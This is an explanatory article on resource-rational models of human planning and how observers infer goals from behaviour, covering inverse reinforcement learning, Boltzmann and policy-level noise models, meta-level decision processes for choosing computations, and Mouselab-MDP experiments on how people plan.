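# Resource-rational models of planning limits, and how observers use them to infer goals

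## What does an observer infer from behaviour, and what is resource-rational analysis?

Resource-rational analysis is a method in cognitive science for building models of how people think. Thinking uses up time, attention and memory, and the method assumes that a mind uses these roughly as well as it can, stopping when further thought would not be worth the resources it takes. Psychologists have used the method mainly to explain errors of judgement and choice. Some researchers now also use it to infer, from a person's actions and a model of their limited planning, what the person wanted and how much effort the planning took. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning, and its counterpart in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

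A walker who wants a coffee is near a good café, three turnings away through the side streets. She passes the first turning and continues along the main road to a worse café further off. Someone watching (the observer) can explain this in several ways. The walker (the agent) may prefer the further café. She may not know that the near one exists, or may know it but not have thought of it today. She may have planned only a turning or two ahead, and so never considered a café three turnings away. She may also have meant to turn and missed it. A friend who thinks she prefers the further café will suggest it next time, but will mention the near one if they think she wasn't paying attention.

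### Describing the walker's problem

To weigh these explanations the observer needs a formal description of the task. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which economists and machine-learning researchers share, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in a survey of how both fields infer preferences from behaviour. An MDP consists of:

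- a set of states S, here the street corners where the walker might stand;
- a set of actions A, here the directions she can take;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), a number for how much the agent values taking action a in state s, here the pleasure of the coffee less the effort of the walk;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ of its full worth.

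A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from following it:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

The best achievable value, V\*, obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, on the assumption that the agent chooses well from there on:

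Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′), with V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a)

If the good coffee is worth 10 to the walker, the worse coffee is worth 8, and each block walked subtracts 1, then the near café, which sells the good coffee three blocks away, has a value of 7, and the further café, which sells the worse coffee five blocks away, has a value of 3. These invented numbers leave out the discount because the walk is so short. By going to the further café, the walker has given up 4 units.

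Solving an MDP exactly takes too much computation for people to do it when planning something as ordinary as going out for coffee. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep of the simplest method takes around |A| × |S|² arithmetic operations, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. Ten features with ten settings each make ten billion states.

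### Working backwards from the walk to the goal

The observer has the opposite problem: the actions are in plain view and the reward function is hidden. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before the walk. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the walk would be if the agent had that reward function. To assign a likelihood, an observer needs a theory of how the agent gets from wanting something to doing something. In inverse planning, the likelihood is that theory, so two observers who see the same walk and hold the same prior can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how people plan.

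Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built psychological models on this rule in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their opening example is a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. They wrote a separate model for each possibility. The first has one fixed goal and can account for a detour only as noise. The second allows the goal to change, and the third allows for a stop along the way.

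In one experiment, sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and judged which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, people rated the goal beyond the gap as less likely, as if reasoning that an agent who wanted that goal would have taken the short cut. Of the three models compared, the one with changeable goals matched their judgements best. None of the models allows for a dot that failed to consider the gap, so the study does not show whether people would ever explain a detour that way.

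Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the machine-learning version of this problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Unlike a copy of the agent's actions, a reward function also gives guidance in situations where nobody has observed the agent. Rawat and Rust's survey describes an application by Barnes and colleagues, who inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The survey also notes that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that more computing power does not remove. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any observed route, because it makes every route optimal.

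### Three theories of how the agent plans

An agent with **perfect planning** always takes the action with the highest Q\*. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, find it remarkable that machine learning still relies on this assumption, or a close variant, after half a century of evidence against it. They explain, fairly, that it is still used because it leads to algorithms that scale up and predictions that carry over to new situations. Taken literally, though, the assumption is brittle. There is nearly always a single best action in each state, so a perfect planner's behaviour never varies, and the model gives any step off the best route a probability of zero.

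**The Boltzmann model.** The agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its true value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q\*(s, a))

Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) describes this as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal. At values of β between these extremes, the agent makes an error less often the more value it loses by it. With β = 1, a walker who values the cafés at 7 and 3 ends up at the worse one about 2% of the time.

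The formula has more than one justification. Economists derive it from an agent who makes no errors but has reasons that the observer cannot see. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a derivation from bounded rationality, in which the agent uses energy to find out which option is best, but argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models. Whatever the justification, the formula contains Q\*, so a Boltzmann agent's choices depend on the correct value of every option, including any that a real walker never thought about.

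**Resource-rational planning.** The agent uses the way of thinking that gives the highest expected reward after subtracting the cost of computation, out of those it is able to run. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, write this for a single decision, slightly simplified here, as

h\* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all h in H

where h is a procedure for reaching a decision, H is the set of procedures that the person's brain can execute, and u is the utility of what comes out. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the procedure ties up, priced at what they could have earned elsewhere and stated in the same units as reward.

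The walker can head straight for the café she has in mind, worth 3, or first work out where the side streets lead. Suppose she believes there is a one-in-four chance that they hide a café worth 7. Thinking then gives her an expected ¼ × 7 + ¾ × 3 = 4, minus the cost of thinking. Suppose also that the better café is there. If thinking costs 0.5, she should think, and she finds it. If thinking costs 1.5, she should head straight for the café she has in mind. She then gets 4 less than the better café was worth, but she has made no mistake given what she knew.

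Now suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the walker has unusual taste, with the two values swapped so that the further café is worth 7 to her and the near one 3. For the resource-rational row below, the observer also considers the two costs of thinking equally likely.

| Theory of planning | Chance of this walk, ordinary taste | Chance of this walk, unusual taste | Resulting belief in unusual taste |
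|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 86% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| Resource-rational | 0.5 | 1 | 18% |

The bottom row depends heavily on what the observer assumes about costs. If only one walker in twenty faced the higher cost, the observer's belief in unusual taste would be 69%. A noisy Boltzmann model also gives nearly the same answer as the resource-rational one, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a single walk, but changing the street might help. If the good café were in plain sight on the main road, still three blocks away, the Boltzmann probabilities would not change, whereas the resource-rational walker would have nothing left to work out and would go in.

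### Where the method comes from

The idea that rational choice has to fit the chooser's limits goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that it can be sensible to take the first option that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing, and the wider idea came to be known as bounded rationality. Lieder and Griffiths complain that later writers, especially in research on cognitive biases that followed Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, often used the phrase without saying what the bounds were, so that infinitely many mechanisms would fit it. By contrast, John Anderson's rational analysis (1990) derived behaviour from a precise statement of the mind's goals and its environment, but made only minimal assumptions about computational limits. Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and others developed in artificial intelligence, offered a way to combine the two approaches. A program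 is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, put these pieces together and named the result resource-rational analysis. They depart from Anderson on where the limits belong. Anderson wrote them into the statement of the problem; Griffiths and colleagues first work out the ideal solution with no limits at all and bring the limits in afterwards, so that a modeller can see what each one changes. Their procedure had four steps. Lieder and Griffiths expanded it to five:

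1. State the problem that some part of cognition solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate that solution, what they cost to run, and what a closer approximation is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in the class that strikes the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the problem or the assumed limits where the predictions fail, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are realistic enough.

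An analysis by Edward Vul and co-workers, which the 2015 paper recounts, applies the procedure to choosing the action most likely to pay off. It assumes that the mind has one elementary operation, imagining a single possible outcome drawn at random according to its probability, and that each draw takes time. If draws took no time, the best policy would be to take endlessly many and always pick the better action. As each draw takes longer, the best number of draws falls, and over a wide range of realistic draw times it is close to one. An agent who decides after one draw will choose an action that pays off 70% of the time on about 70% of occasions. People do behave like this, and psychologists had long considered it irrational.

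Step 5 is a reason for caution, because a modeller who can keep adjusting the costs can probably fit a wide range of behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths allow the modeller to stop even when people still depart substantially from the predictions, provided she has made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right. They present resource rationality as a way to turn assumptions into exact models, not as a finished theory of the mind, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also don't assume that the walker solves the optimisation in her head, which would itself take thought. They think evolution, development and learning have mostly found the good procedures already, and the walker just uses one. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths have since written a book on the approach, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026).

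### Limited agents and resource-rational agents

A model can include limits on planning without being resource-rational. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulates players of Mouselab-MDP, a laboratory game in which a player pays to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree and then picks a path through it. Each simulated player looks one, two or three steps ahead and remembers only the last few rewards uncovered. The observer tries to infer the player's planning depth and memory limit from the play. Both are fixed properties of the player, and nothing in the model explains why a player looks two steps ahead rather than three.

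*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) uses the same game but gives the player a cost for looking further into the future, so the player chooses how far ahead to plan. A person with a high cost will plan only a short way ahead, and planning that looks poor to an observer may be the best available once the observer accounts for that cost.

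The two kinds of agent can behave identically in one task and differently in the next. Suppose the value of everything in the walker's problem doubles, but the cost of thinking stays the same. If she can never look more than two turnings ahead, she still goes past the side streets. If she skipped the thinking because it cost 1.5 and its expected gain was only 1, that gain is now 2, so she stops to work out where the side streets go. Dubey and colleagues themselves cite findings by Zhu and co-workers (2025) that people's strategic reasoning shifts with the decision environment, which is hard to explain with a fixed budget. If the walker's cost of thinking is stable, an observer who estimates it can also predict how far ahead she will look on another street, whereas a planning depth of two describes her only on this one.

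## What goes wrong if the observer assumes perfect planning or random error?

An observer cannot distinguish a noisy Boltzmann agent from a resource-rational one by watching a single walk, but can by comparing the agent's behavior on a pair of tasks, such as the two mazes below. The idea comes from *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023), which presents a method for inferring how much search an agent runs before it acts.

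### Two mazes with the same values

An agent can leave each of two mazes by an orange goal or a blue goal, both ten steps away. In the first maze, both routes are easy to find, and the agent goes to orange. In the second, the route to orange winds past many dead ends and takes a lot of search to find, and the agent goes to blue. Most people would probably guess that the agent prefers orange but failed to find the way in the second maze.

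Under the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing orange is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_orange − R_blue)))

where R is what each goal is worth after the cost of the ten steps. Nothing in the formula depends on how hard a route is to find, so p is the same in both mazes. The chance of orange in the first and blue in the second is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. It reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2, when the two goals are worth the same to the agent or β is zero and it chooses at random. The best explanation open to a Boltzmann observer is therefore that the agent does not care where it ends up.

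In a limited-search model, the agent prefers orange but searches too little to find it in the hard maze. If this model gives each of the two choices a probability of 0.95, the pair has a likelihood of 0.95² = 0.9025, about 3.6 times the Boltzmann maximum. After five such pairs, the ratio is about 610. An observer who initially thought limited search one tenth as plausible as random error would still favour random error after one pair, but would favour limited search by about 60 to 1 after five. If the agent had instead gone to blue in the easy maze and orange in the hard one, the evidence would have favoured the Boltzmann model, because the limited-search likelihood would have been only 0.0025, while the Boltzmann maximum would still have been 1/4.

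More data will not correct the Boltzmann observer's error. Suppose the agent always takes orange in easy mazes and blue in hard ones. An observer who watches eight easy mazes and two hard ones will estimate p at 0.8 and conclude that the agent prefers orange, while one who watches two easy mazes and eight hard ones will estimate p at 0.2 and conclude that it prefers blue.

Economists call the assumption behind this Simple Scalability, meaning that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on where the two sit on a single scale of utility. Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that the widely used logit and probit models both make this assumption, and gives health insurance as an example of where it can fail. Plans differ in price, doctors and covered services, so people may choose erratically even when one plan is much better, and their mistakes may leave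 them worse off than the standard models imply. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes measuring how easy two options are to compare by dividing their difference in value by how much they differ feature by feature.

Si also gives a reason to be careful with data pooled from many people. In one snack experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. Simple Scalability then requires them to choose KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. This could be because KitKats and fruit snacks are hard to compare, or because the group mixes people with different fixed tastes, none of whom finds anything hard to compare. In the two experiments Si analysed, mixed tastes explained the data better than difficulty did. The maze argument therefore works only if the same agent is in both mazes.

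### What a perfect planner must have wanted

A perfect planner takes whichever goal it values more, orange or blue, both times. If an agent takes orange once and blue once, no reward function that gives the two goals different rewards fits both choices.

The observer can still explain both choices by supposing an exact tie, since a perfect planner may break a tie either way. A small change to the mazes rules out this explanation. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward, and orange is now eleven steps away in the easy maze and nine in the hard one, with blue still at ten. A perfect planner that chooses orange in the easy maze must value it at least 1 more than blue, but choosing blue in the hard maze requires it to value orange at least 1 less than blue.

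The observer's other option is to invent a reward. If the reward function can depend on places as well as goals, a large penalty on one square of the winding route makes the agent's detour to blue optimal. The observer then wrongly concludes that the agent dislikes that square. A helper with this belief would keep the agent out of that corridor, when a hint about the first turning would have got it to orange. The penalty also doesn't help predict what the agent will do in the next hard maze, which has different squares.

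### Why observers still use random error

The Boltzmann model is simple, as it adds only one number to the reward function, and it assumes very little. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), suppose that the observer knows only that the agent's choices earn a satisfactory reward on average. Of all the choice rules that meet this condition, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random and adds no further assumption about the person. This is a good argument for using the rule when the observer knows nothing else, but it does not cover an observer who can see that one route is much harder to find.

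The derivation from bounded rationality, in which the agent spends energy to find the best option, does not remove the problem either. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version in which this energy depends only on how far the agent's choice probabilities move from their starting values. Moving from an even chance to a 95% chance of choosing orange therefore takes the same energy in the hard maze as in the easy one.

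Assuming random error is most useful when the observer doesn't know why its model fails. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of a person, rather than as a measure of how rational the person is. When someone stops moving as predicted, the robot lowers β and plans more cautiously. It can do this without identifying the cause, which may be something it cannot sense.

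Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how far this tolerance goes. They simulated people with various biases moving around a grid. One observer fixed β at 1, and another first estimated it from tasks with a known reward. Estimating β gave better inferences when the simulated people were short-sighted, or cared mainly about the most intense reward on a route. It didn't improve inferences about optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. Inferences made with the estimated β were also often much worse than those of an observer who knew the true bias. In a study with seven real people, estimating β helped when they demonstrated a route using deliberately slippery controls.

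Ghosal and colleagues advise an observer who is unsure of β to guess low. Suppose orange is really worth 1 more than blue to the agent in the mazes. The probability that the agent chooses blue is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so an observer who assumes β = 5 would almost rule out the true values after a single failure to find orange. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that, with little data, its method did best when it assumed the agent was noisier than the agent really was.

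Even a good estimate of β may reveal little about how well someone understands a problem. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that a person's choices can become less random while her expected payoff falls. Her payoff depends on how much she loses from each error, which the randomness of her choices does not reflect. Less random choices do go with higher expected payoffs under some conditions, which logit models satisfy, but an observer has to assume that those conditions hold.

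### Letting the noise vary

An error is unstructured if it is an independent slip whose probability depends only on how much worse it makes the outcome. It is structured if its probability also depends on something an observer could learn, such as the difficulty of the task, who the person is, or what the person did last time. The agent's errors in the mazes are structured, because they all occur in the hard maze. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, an observer who treated structured error as noise sometimes did worse than one who made no inference at all.

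One remedy is to let the amount of noise depend on the situation. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use the formula

π(a | s) = ρ π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where π\* is the best policy, |A| is the number of actions and ρ is the person's expertise in state s, between 0 and 1. Each state calls for certain skills, and ρ is high when the person has them. The method learns both from records of who did what, and it beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess. It learns a policy to copy rather than a reward function, but an observer who wants the reward function can use the same kind of noise.

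ρ can be close to 1 in the easy maze, which makes orange nearly certain, and can fall to 0 in the hard maze, which makes the two goals equally likely. The pair of choices then has a likelihood of up to 1/2, twice the Boltzmann maximum. But an agent with no expertise would choose at random in the hard maze, and this agent goes to blue there every time, so after five pairs the limited-search model is still about 19 times more likely. The observer also has to assume that noise rises with difficulty. Otherwise, the choices fit equally well with an agent who prefers blue and is expert in the hard maze but has no expertise in the easy one.

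Noise can also vary between people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person their own β and their own error about the reward function, so someone can be consistently wrong about what the task rewards. But a person's error is the same in both mazes, so if the reward depends only on which goal the agent reaches, the pair again has a likelihood of at most 1/4. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to modelling attention by giving each feature of a task its own β and raising it for demonstrations in which the robot has asked the person to attend to that feature.

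### Putting the noise on whole policies

People often make the same error repeatedly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model this by supposing that a person makes one noisy choice of policy and then sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the value of policy π. Poor policies are less likely than good ones, but a person who has a poor policy will keep following it.

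In their example, someone can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days running. An ordinary Boltzmann observer who already knows her reward function learns nothing from this, and predicts B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Suppose there are only two habits, one person in ten has the habit of taking A, and people follow their habit 95% of the time. The new model then puts the chance of A at 14% at the start, 66% after one day of watching her take A, and 95% after four.

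In the maze example, if each policy always does the same thing in the same maze, the policy of taking orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one still has a probability of at most 1/4. But the agent chooses its policy only once, so five visits to each maze have a likelihood of up to 1/4, compared with at most 1/1,024 under the ordinary Boltzmann model. The policy distribution also misleads the observer less about the goal. Under it, the visits favour the hypothesis that the agent is indifferent over the hypothesis that its preference gives orange a 90% chance by only 2.8 to 1, compared with about 165 to 1 under the ordinary model.

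However, a policy that fails in the easy maze and succeeds in the hard one earns the same reward, so the distribution gives it the same probability. An observer can learn that this agent misses orange in this maze, but has no reason to expect the agent to miss it in the next hard maze. If the five pairs were ten different mazes, the advantage over the ordinary model would disappear.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies, aiming for both high reward and variety. They also weighted this distribution of policies towards people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state. They tested the distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The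 policy distribution, which had not learned from any recordings, did almost as well as a model that had learned to imitate other recorded players.

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player does nothing, so a version with no knowledge of the reward function looked nearly as good just by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, that version did poorly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the policy distribution still beat both. They also used the policy distribution to train robot teammates, which did better than teammates trained with the Boltzmann model, though the teammates were tested with a program that imitated people.

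The reward function was known in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if an observer's model cannot explain people's behaviour when their reward is known, the observer cannot use it to infer an unknown reward. They expected their own model to infer rewards better, but left testing this to future work.

Laidlaw's later work relied more on recordings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for people constructing houses in the game Minecraft. They compared eight models of the human player, which did not include the policy distribution. A model close to the Boltzmann one was the worst at predicting real players' actions, and it built 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people built 80%. The best imitation model predicted actions most accurately but built only 41%. Adding planning to it made it slightly less accurate but raised the figure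 to 75%.

Two projects from late 2026 model specific human limits instead. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train game-playing agents with partners that have human-like reaction delays and miss small changes in speed and tilt. Early results indicate that these partners play more like people than unconstrained ones do, but the study with human teammates is still to come.

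Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the number of steps an agent looks ahead vary with its situation. They compared this with a standard method that assumes noisy planning over the whole task. Their method raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Some of the gain may come from flexibility, since the new method blends several policies while the standard one uses only one. The better predictions also don't show that the inferred rewards are closer to what these people wanted, because nobody measured that independently.

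## How should an agent decide how much to think?

In the café example, the walker decided just once whether to work out where the side streets lead. Planning usually takes a series of such decisions. She might think about one side street, realise that it leads nowhere, and then choose between thinking about the next one and setting off. Researchers can describe this series with the same mathematics as the walk itself, by treating each step of thinking as an action that takes time or effort and changes what she knows.

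*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much each is expected to improve the final decision. Good wanted to use it in chess programs, because a program that searches every line of play to the same depth wastes effort on moves it was never likely to make.

### A decision process for thinking

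A meta-level Markov decision process is an MDP in which the decisions are about thinking. It consists of:

- states, which are the agent's beliefs b about the task;
- actions, which are the computations c that the agent can run, plus one more action, "stop and act";
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that a computation will change the agent's beliefs in one way or another;
- a reward function, which charges for every computation and pays out when the agent stops.

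The reward function has two parts:

r(b, c) = −cost(c)

r(b, stop) = max over plans of E[return of the plan | b]

When the agent stops thinking, it follows the plan that looks best given its beliefs. Its total reward is the reward it expects from that plan, minus a penalty for all the thinking it did beforehand. Thinking therefore increases this total only if it leads to a better plan.

The value of computation (VOC), which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined in 1991, is how much better off the agent would be if it ran a computation than if it stopped now:

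VOC(c, b) = Q\*(b, c) − Q\*(b, stop)

Here Q\*(b, c) is the expected total reward of running c and then continuing optimally, minus all computation costs. The agent should run the computation with the highest VOC, and stop once none has a VOC above zero.

Finding Q\* is hard because it depends on every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald's one-step, or myopic, approximation ignores these and treats each computation as if it were the last:

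VOC₁(c, b) = E[r(b′, stop)] − r(b, stop) − cost(c)

where b′ is what the agent will believe after the computation. The formula compares the best plan after thinking with the best plan now, and subtracts the cost of one step.

### A worked step in the Mouselab-MDP task

An observer cannot see a person's computations, but in the Mouselab-MDP game, the rewards that players pay to uncover show what they are considering. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, describe a common version in which the player leads a spider through a "web of cash". The spider goes left, up or right, continues one step in the same direction, and then turns left or right, so there are six paths through twelve locations. Each location holds a gain or a loss, which the player collects only if the spider goes there. The player can uncover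 amounts only before moving, for $1 of game money each.

In this version, the amounts grow with distance. Each location is equally likely to hold −4, −2, 2 or 4 at the first step; −8, −4, 4 or 8 at the second; and −48, −24, 24 or 48 at the last.

Before the player has looked at anything, every path has an expected total of 0. Suppose she uncovers one final-step reward. If it is a loss, she will take a different path, which still has an expected total of 0. If it is 24 or 48, she will take the path that leads to it. On average, she can then expect

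¼ × 48 + ¼ × 24 + ½ × 0 = 18

The look has improved her expected result by 18, or by 17 after the fee. The same calculation for the other steps gives much smaller gains:

| Where the player looks first | Average gain | After the fee |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second step | 3 | 2 |
| Final step | 18 | 17 |

She should therefore start at the end of the map. What she should do next depends on what she finds:

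- If she finds a loss, the best path still has an expected total of 0, so another final-step look is again worth 18.
- If she finds 24, another final-step look helps only if it uncovers a 48. That would be an improvement of 24 with a probability of ¼, which makes the look worth 6, and she should still pay for it.
- If she finds 48, she should stop. No other final-step reward is higher, and no single reward earlier on the path is bad enough to make her switch. Another look would gain her nothing and cost her 1.

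A player who follows this rule keeps uncovering final-step rewards until she finds a 48 or has uncovered them all. About 82% of maps contain a 48, and she uncovers 3.3 final-step rewards on average. If there is no 48, the smaller rewards can become worth uncovering, because they can break a tie between two paths with equal final rewards.

If the fee were more than 18, no single look would ever be worth its fee. Hay and colleagues prove that when this is true of every belief the agent could reach, the best strategy is to stop at once, even if the agent could take several looks in a row. The player would therefore take a path without looking at anything.

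### When one step ahead is too short

The one-step approximation works well on this map, but it can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose a player has found a path worth 50. Another path has only two rewards, both unseen, and each is equally likely to be −48, −24, 24 or 48. One look cannot change her choice, because even a 48 would leave the other path's expected value below 50. The one-step value is therefore −1, the fee for looking, and a myopic player stops. But looking at both rewards could reveal that the other path is worth 72 or 96. If she looks at one reward, and looks at the other only if the first is a gain, she improves her result by an average of 5.6 before fees, which average 1.5.

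Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best strategy also continues, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, while two or more could be.

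They also measured the loss in a simpler problem, where an agent predicts which of two outcomes will happen and can first gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each. They trained a rule that combines the one-step value with the value of knowing everything. Across the penalties at which it is best to gather more than one piece, this rule scored 20% higher on average than the one-step rule. It was never more than about 5% below the best possible score.

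Even so, the approximation can be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built it into a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions the same way, and it examined far fewer positions. Russell and Wefald also showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general.

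Hay and colleagues show that, on average, an agent should run no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from its result. If knowing everything would improve the result by 40, and each computation subtracts 1, the agent should average no more than 40 computations, though it may run more for a particular decision.

On a particular occasion, though, it can be right to think for much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent can simulate the uncertain option with a little effort. Each simulated success or failure shifts its belief. After equal numbers of each, its belief is back where it started, so if thinking was worthwhile then, it still is, regardless of the effort already made. An observer therefore cannot conclude that someone is thinking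 badly because they deliberate for a long time over a minor choice.

### Do people plan this way?

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2018) calculated the optimal strategy exactly and compared people's clicks with it. In their first experiment, 51 people each solved 30 maps with the layout described above. Every location held −10, −5, 5 or 10, and each click cost 1. People had to spend at least seven seconds on each map, which reduced the time they could save by not planning.

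They compared the optimal strategy with five others and with random clicking. The four classic search strategies could also stop at a path that was good enough, or give up on a path that looked bad. The table shows the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. A lower BIC is better.

| Model | What it looks at next | BIC |
|---|---|---|
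| Optimal | The location with the highest value of computation | 30,625 |
| Best-first search | The path that looks most promising so far | 31,744 |
| Breadth-first search | All the first steps, then all the second steps, and so on | 32,387 |
| Depth-first search | One path to its end, then back up a step at a time | 32,454 |
| Progressive deepening | One path to its end, then another from the start | 32,476 |
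| Directed cognition | A group of locations on one path, chosen as if no more looks would follow | 34,025 |
| Random | Any location | 34,579 |

The optimal model clearly fit best, but it improved on random clicking by only 11.5% on a standard measure of fit. This is partly because many clicks on a symmetrical map are equivalent, so no model can predict which one a person will choose.

People scored 6.54 points per map, about 70% of the optimal strategy's 9.33. Almost all of the shortfall came from planning, since 98.6% of the time they took the best path given what they had uncovered. About 45% of their planning decisions were suboptimal, but most of these mistakes did little harm, and the computations they chose had 87% of the highest possible value. In about 28% of the mistakes people stopped too early, and in 6% they stopped too late. In the rest, they clicked somewhere other than where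 the optimal strategy would have.

In these misplaced clicks, people tended to look at locations in the order they would travel through them. They preferred first-step rewards to second-step rewards by 73% to 10%, although the two were equally informative. Callaway and colleagues suggest that imagining actions in a future situation may take more effort than imagining them in the present one. If so, some of these clicks count as errors only because the model treats every look as equally effortful.

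People also differed greatly from each other. One person's planning decisions never agreed with the optimal strategy, while another's agreed 81% of the time.

The second experiment tested whether people change their strategy when the best strategy changes. One group played the map from the worked example, where the largest amounts are at the end, and another played a version with the order reversed. The instructions told both groups which version they had. People first clicked on a final-step reward 95% of the time when the largest amounts were at the end, and 0.3% of the time in the reversed version. The optimal strategy stops on finding a 48 at the end, and the first group did so 82% of the time. Both groups earned about 80% of the optimal score. None of the classic search strategies can explain why people started at the end.

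In this experiment, Callaway and colleagues excluded 16 of the 69 people they recruited, either for failing a quiz or for never clicking during training. Someone who never clicks may have misunderstood the task, or may find that planning takes more effort than it's worth. Excluding such people could make the remaining participants look more alike, and more willing to plan, than people in general.

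### A larger test

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) followed this with four experiments in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. They compared the optimal model with 48 alternatives, which combined each of three search orders with every subset of four rules for stopping or ruling out paths. In the first experiment, 95 people had to wait three seconds after each click instead of paying a fee, and could click only next to the start or to a location they had already uncovered.

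The map had only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of looks, so a route alone reveals very little about how someone planned it. The optimal model again predicted the clicks best overall. For individual people, however, it was the best model for 45, while a version of best-first search was best for 41. Best-first search is nearly optimal on this map, so the two models are hard to tell apart.

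The next experiment separated them by moving the large rewards. The optimal strategy resembles breadth-first search when the large rewards are at the start of each path, depth-first search when they are at the end, and best-first search when rewards are the same size throughout. On each map, the strategy that suited it best also predicted people's clicks best of the three. Someone who always used best-first search would not have shown this change.

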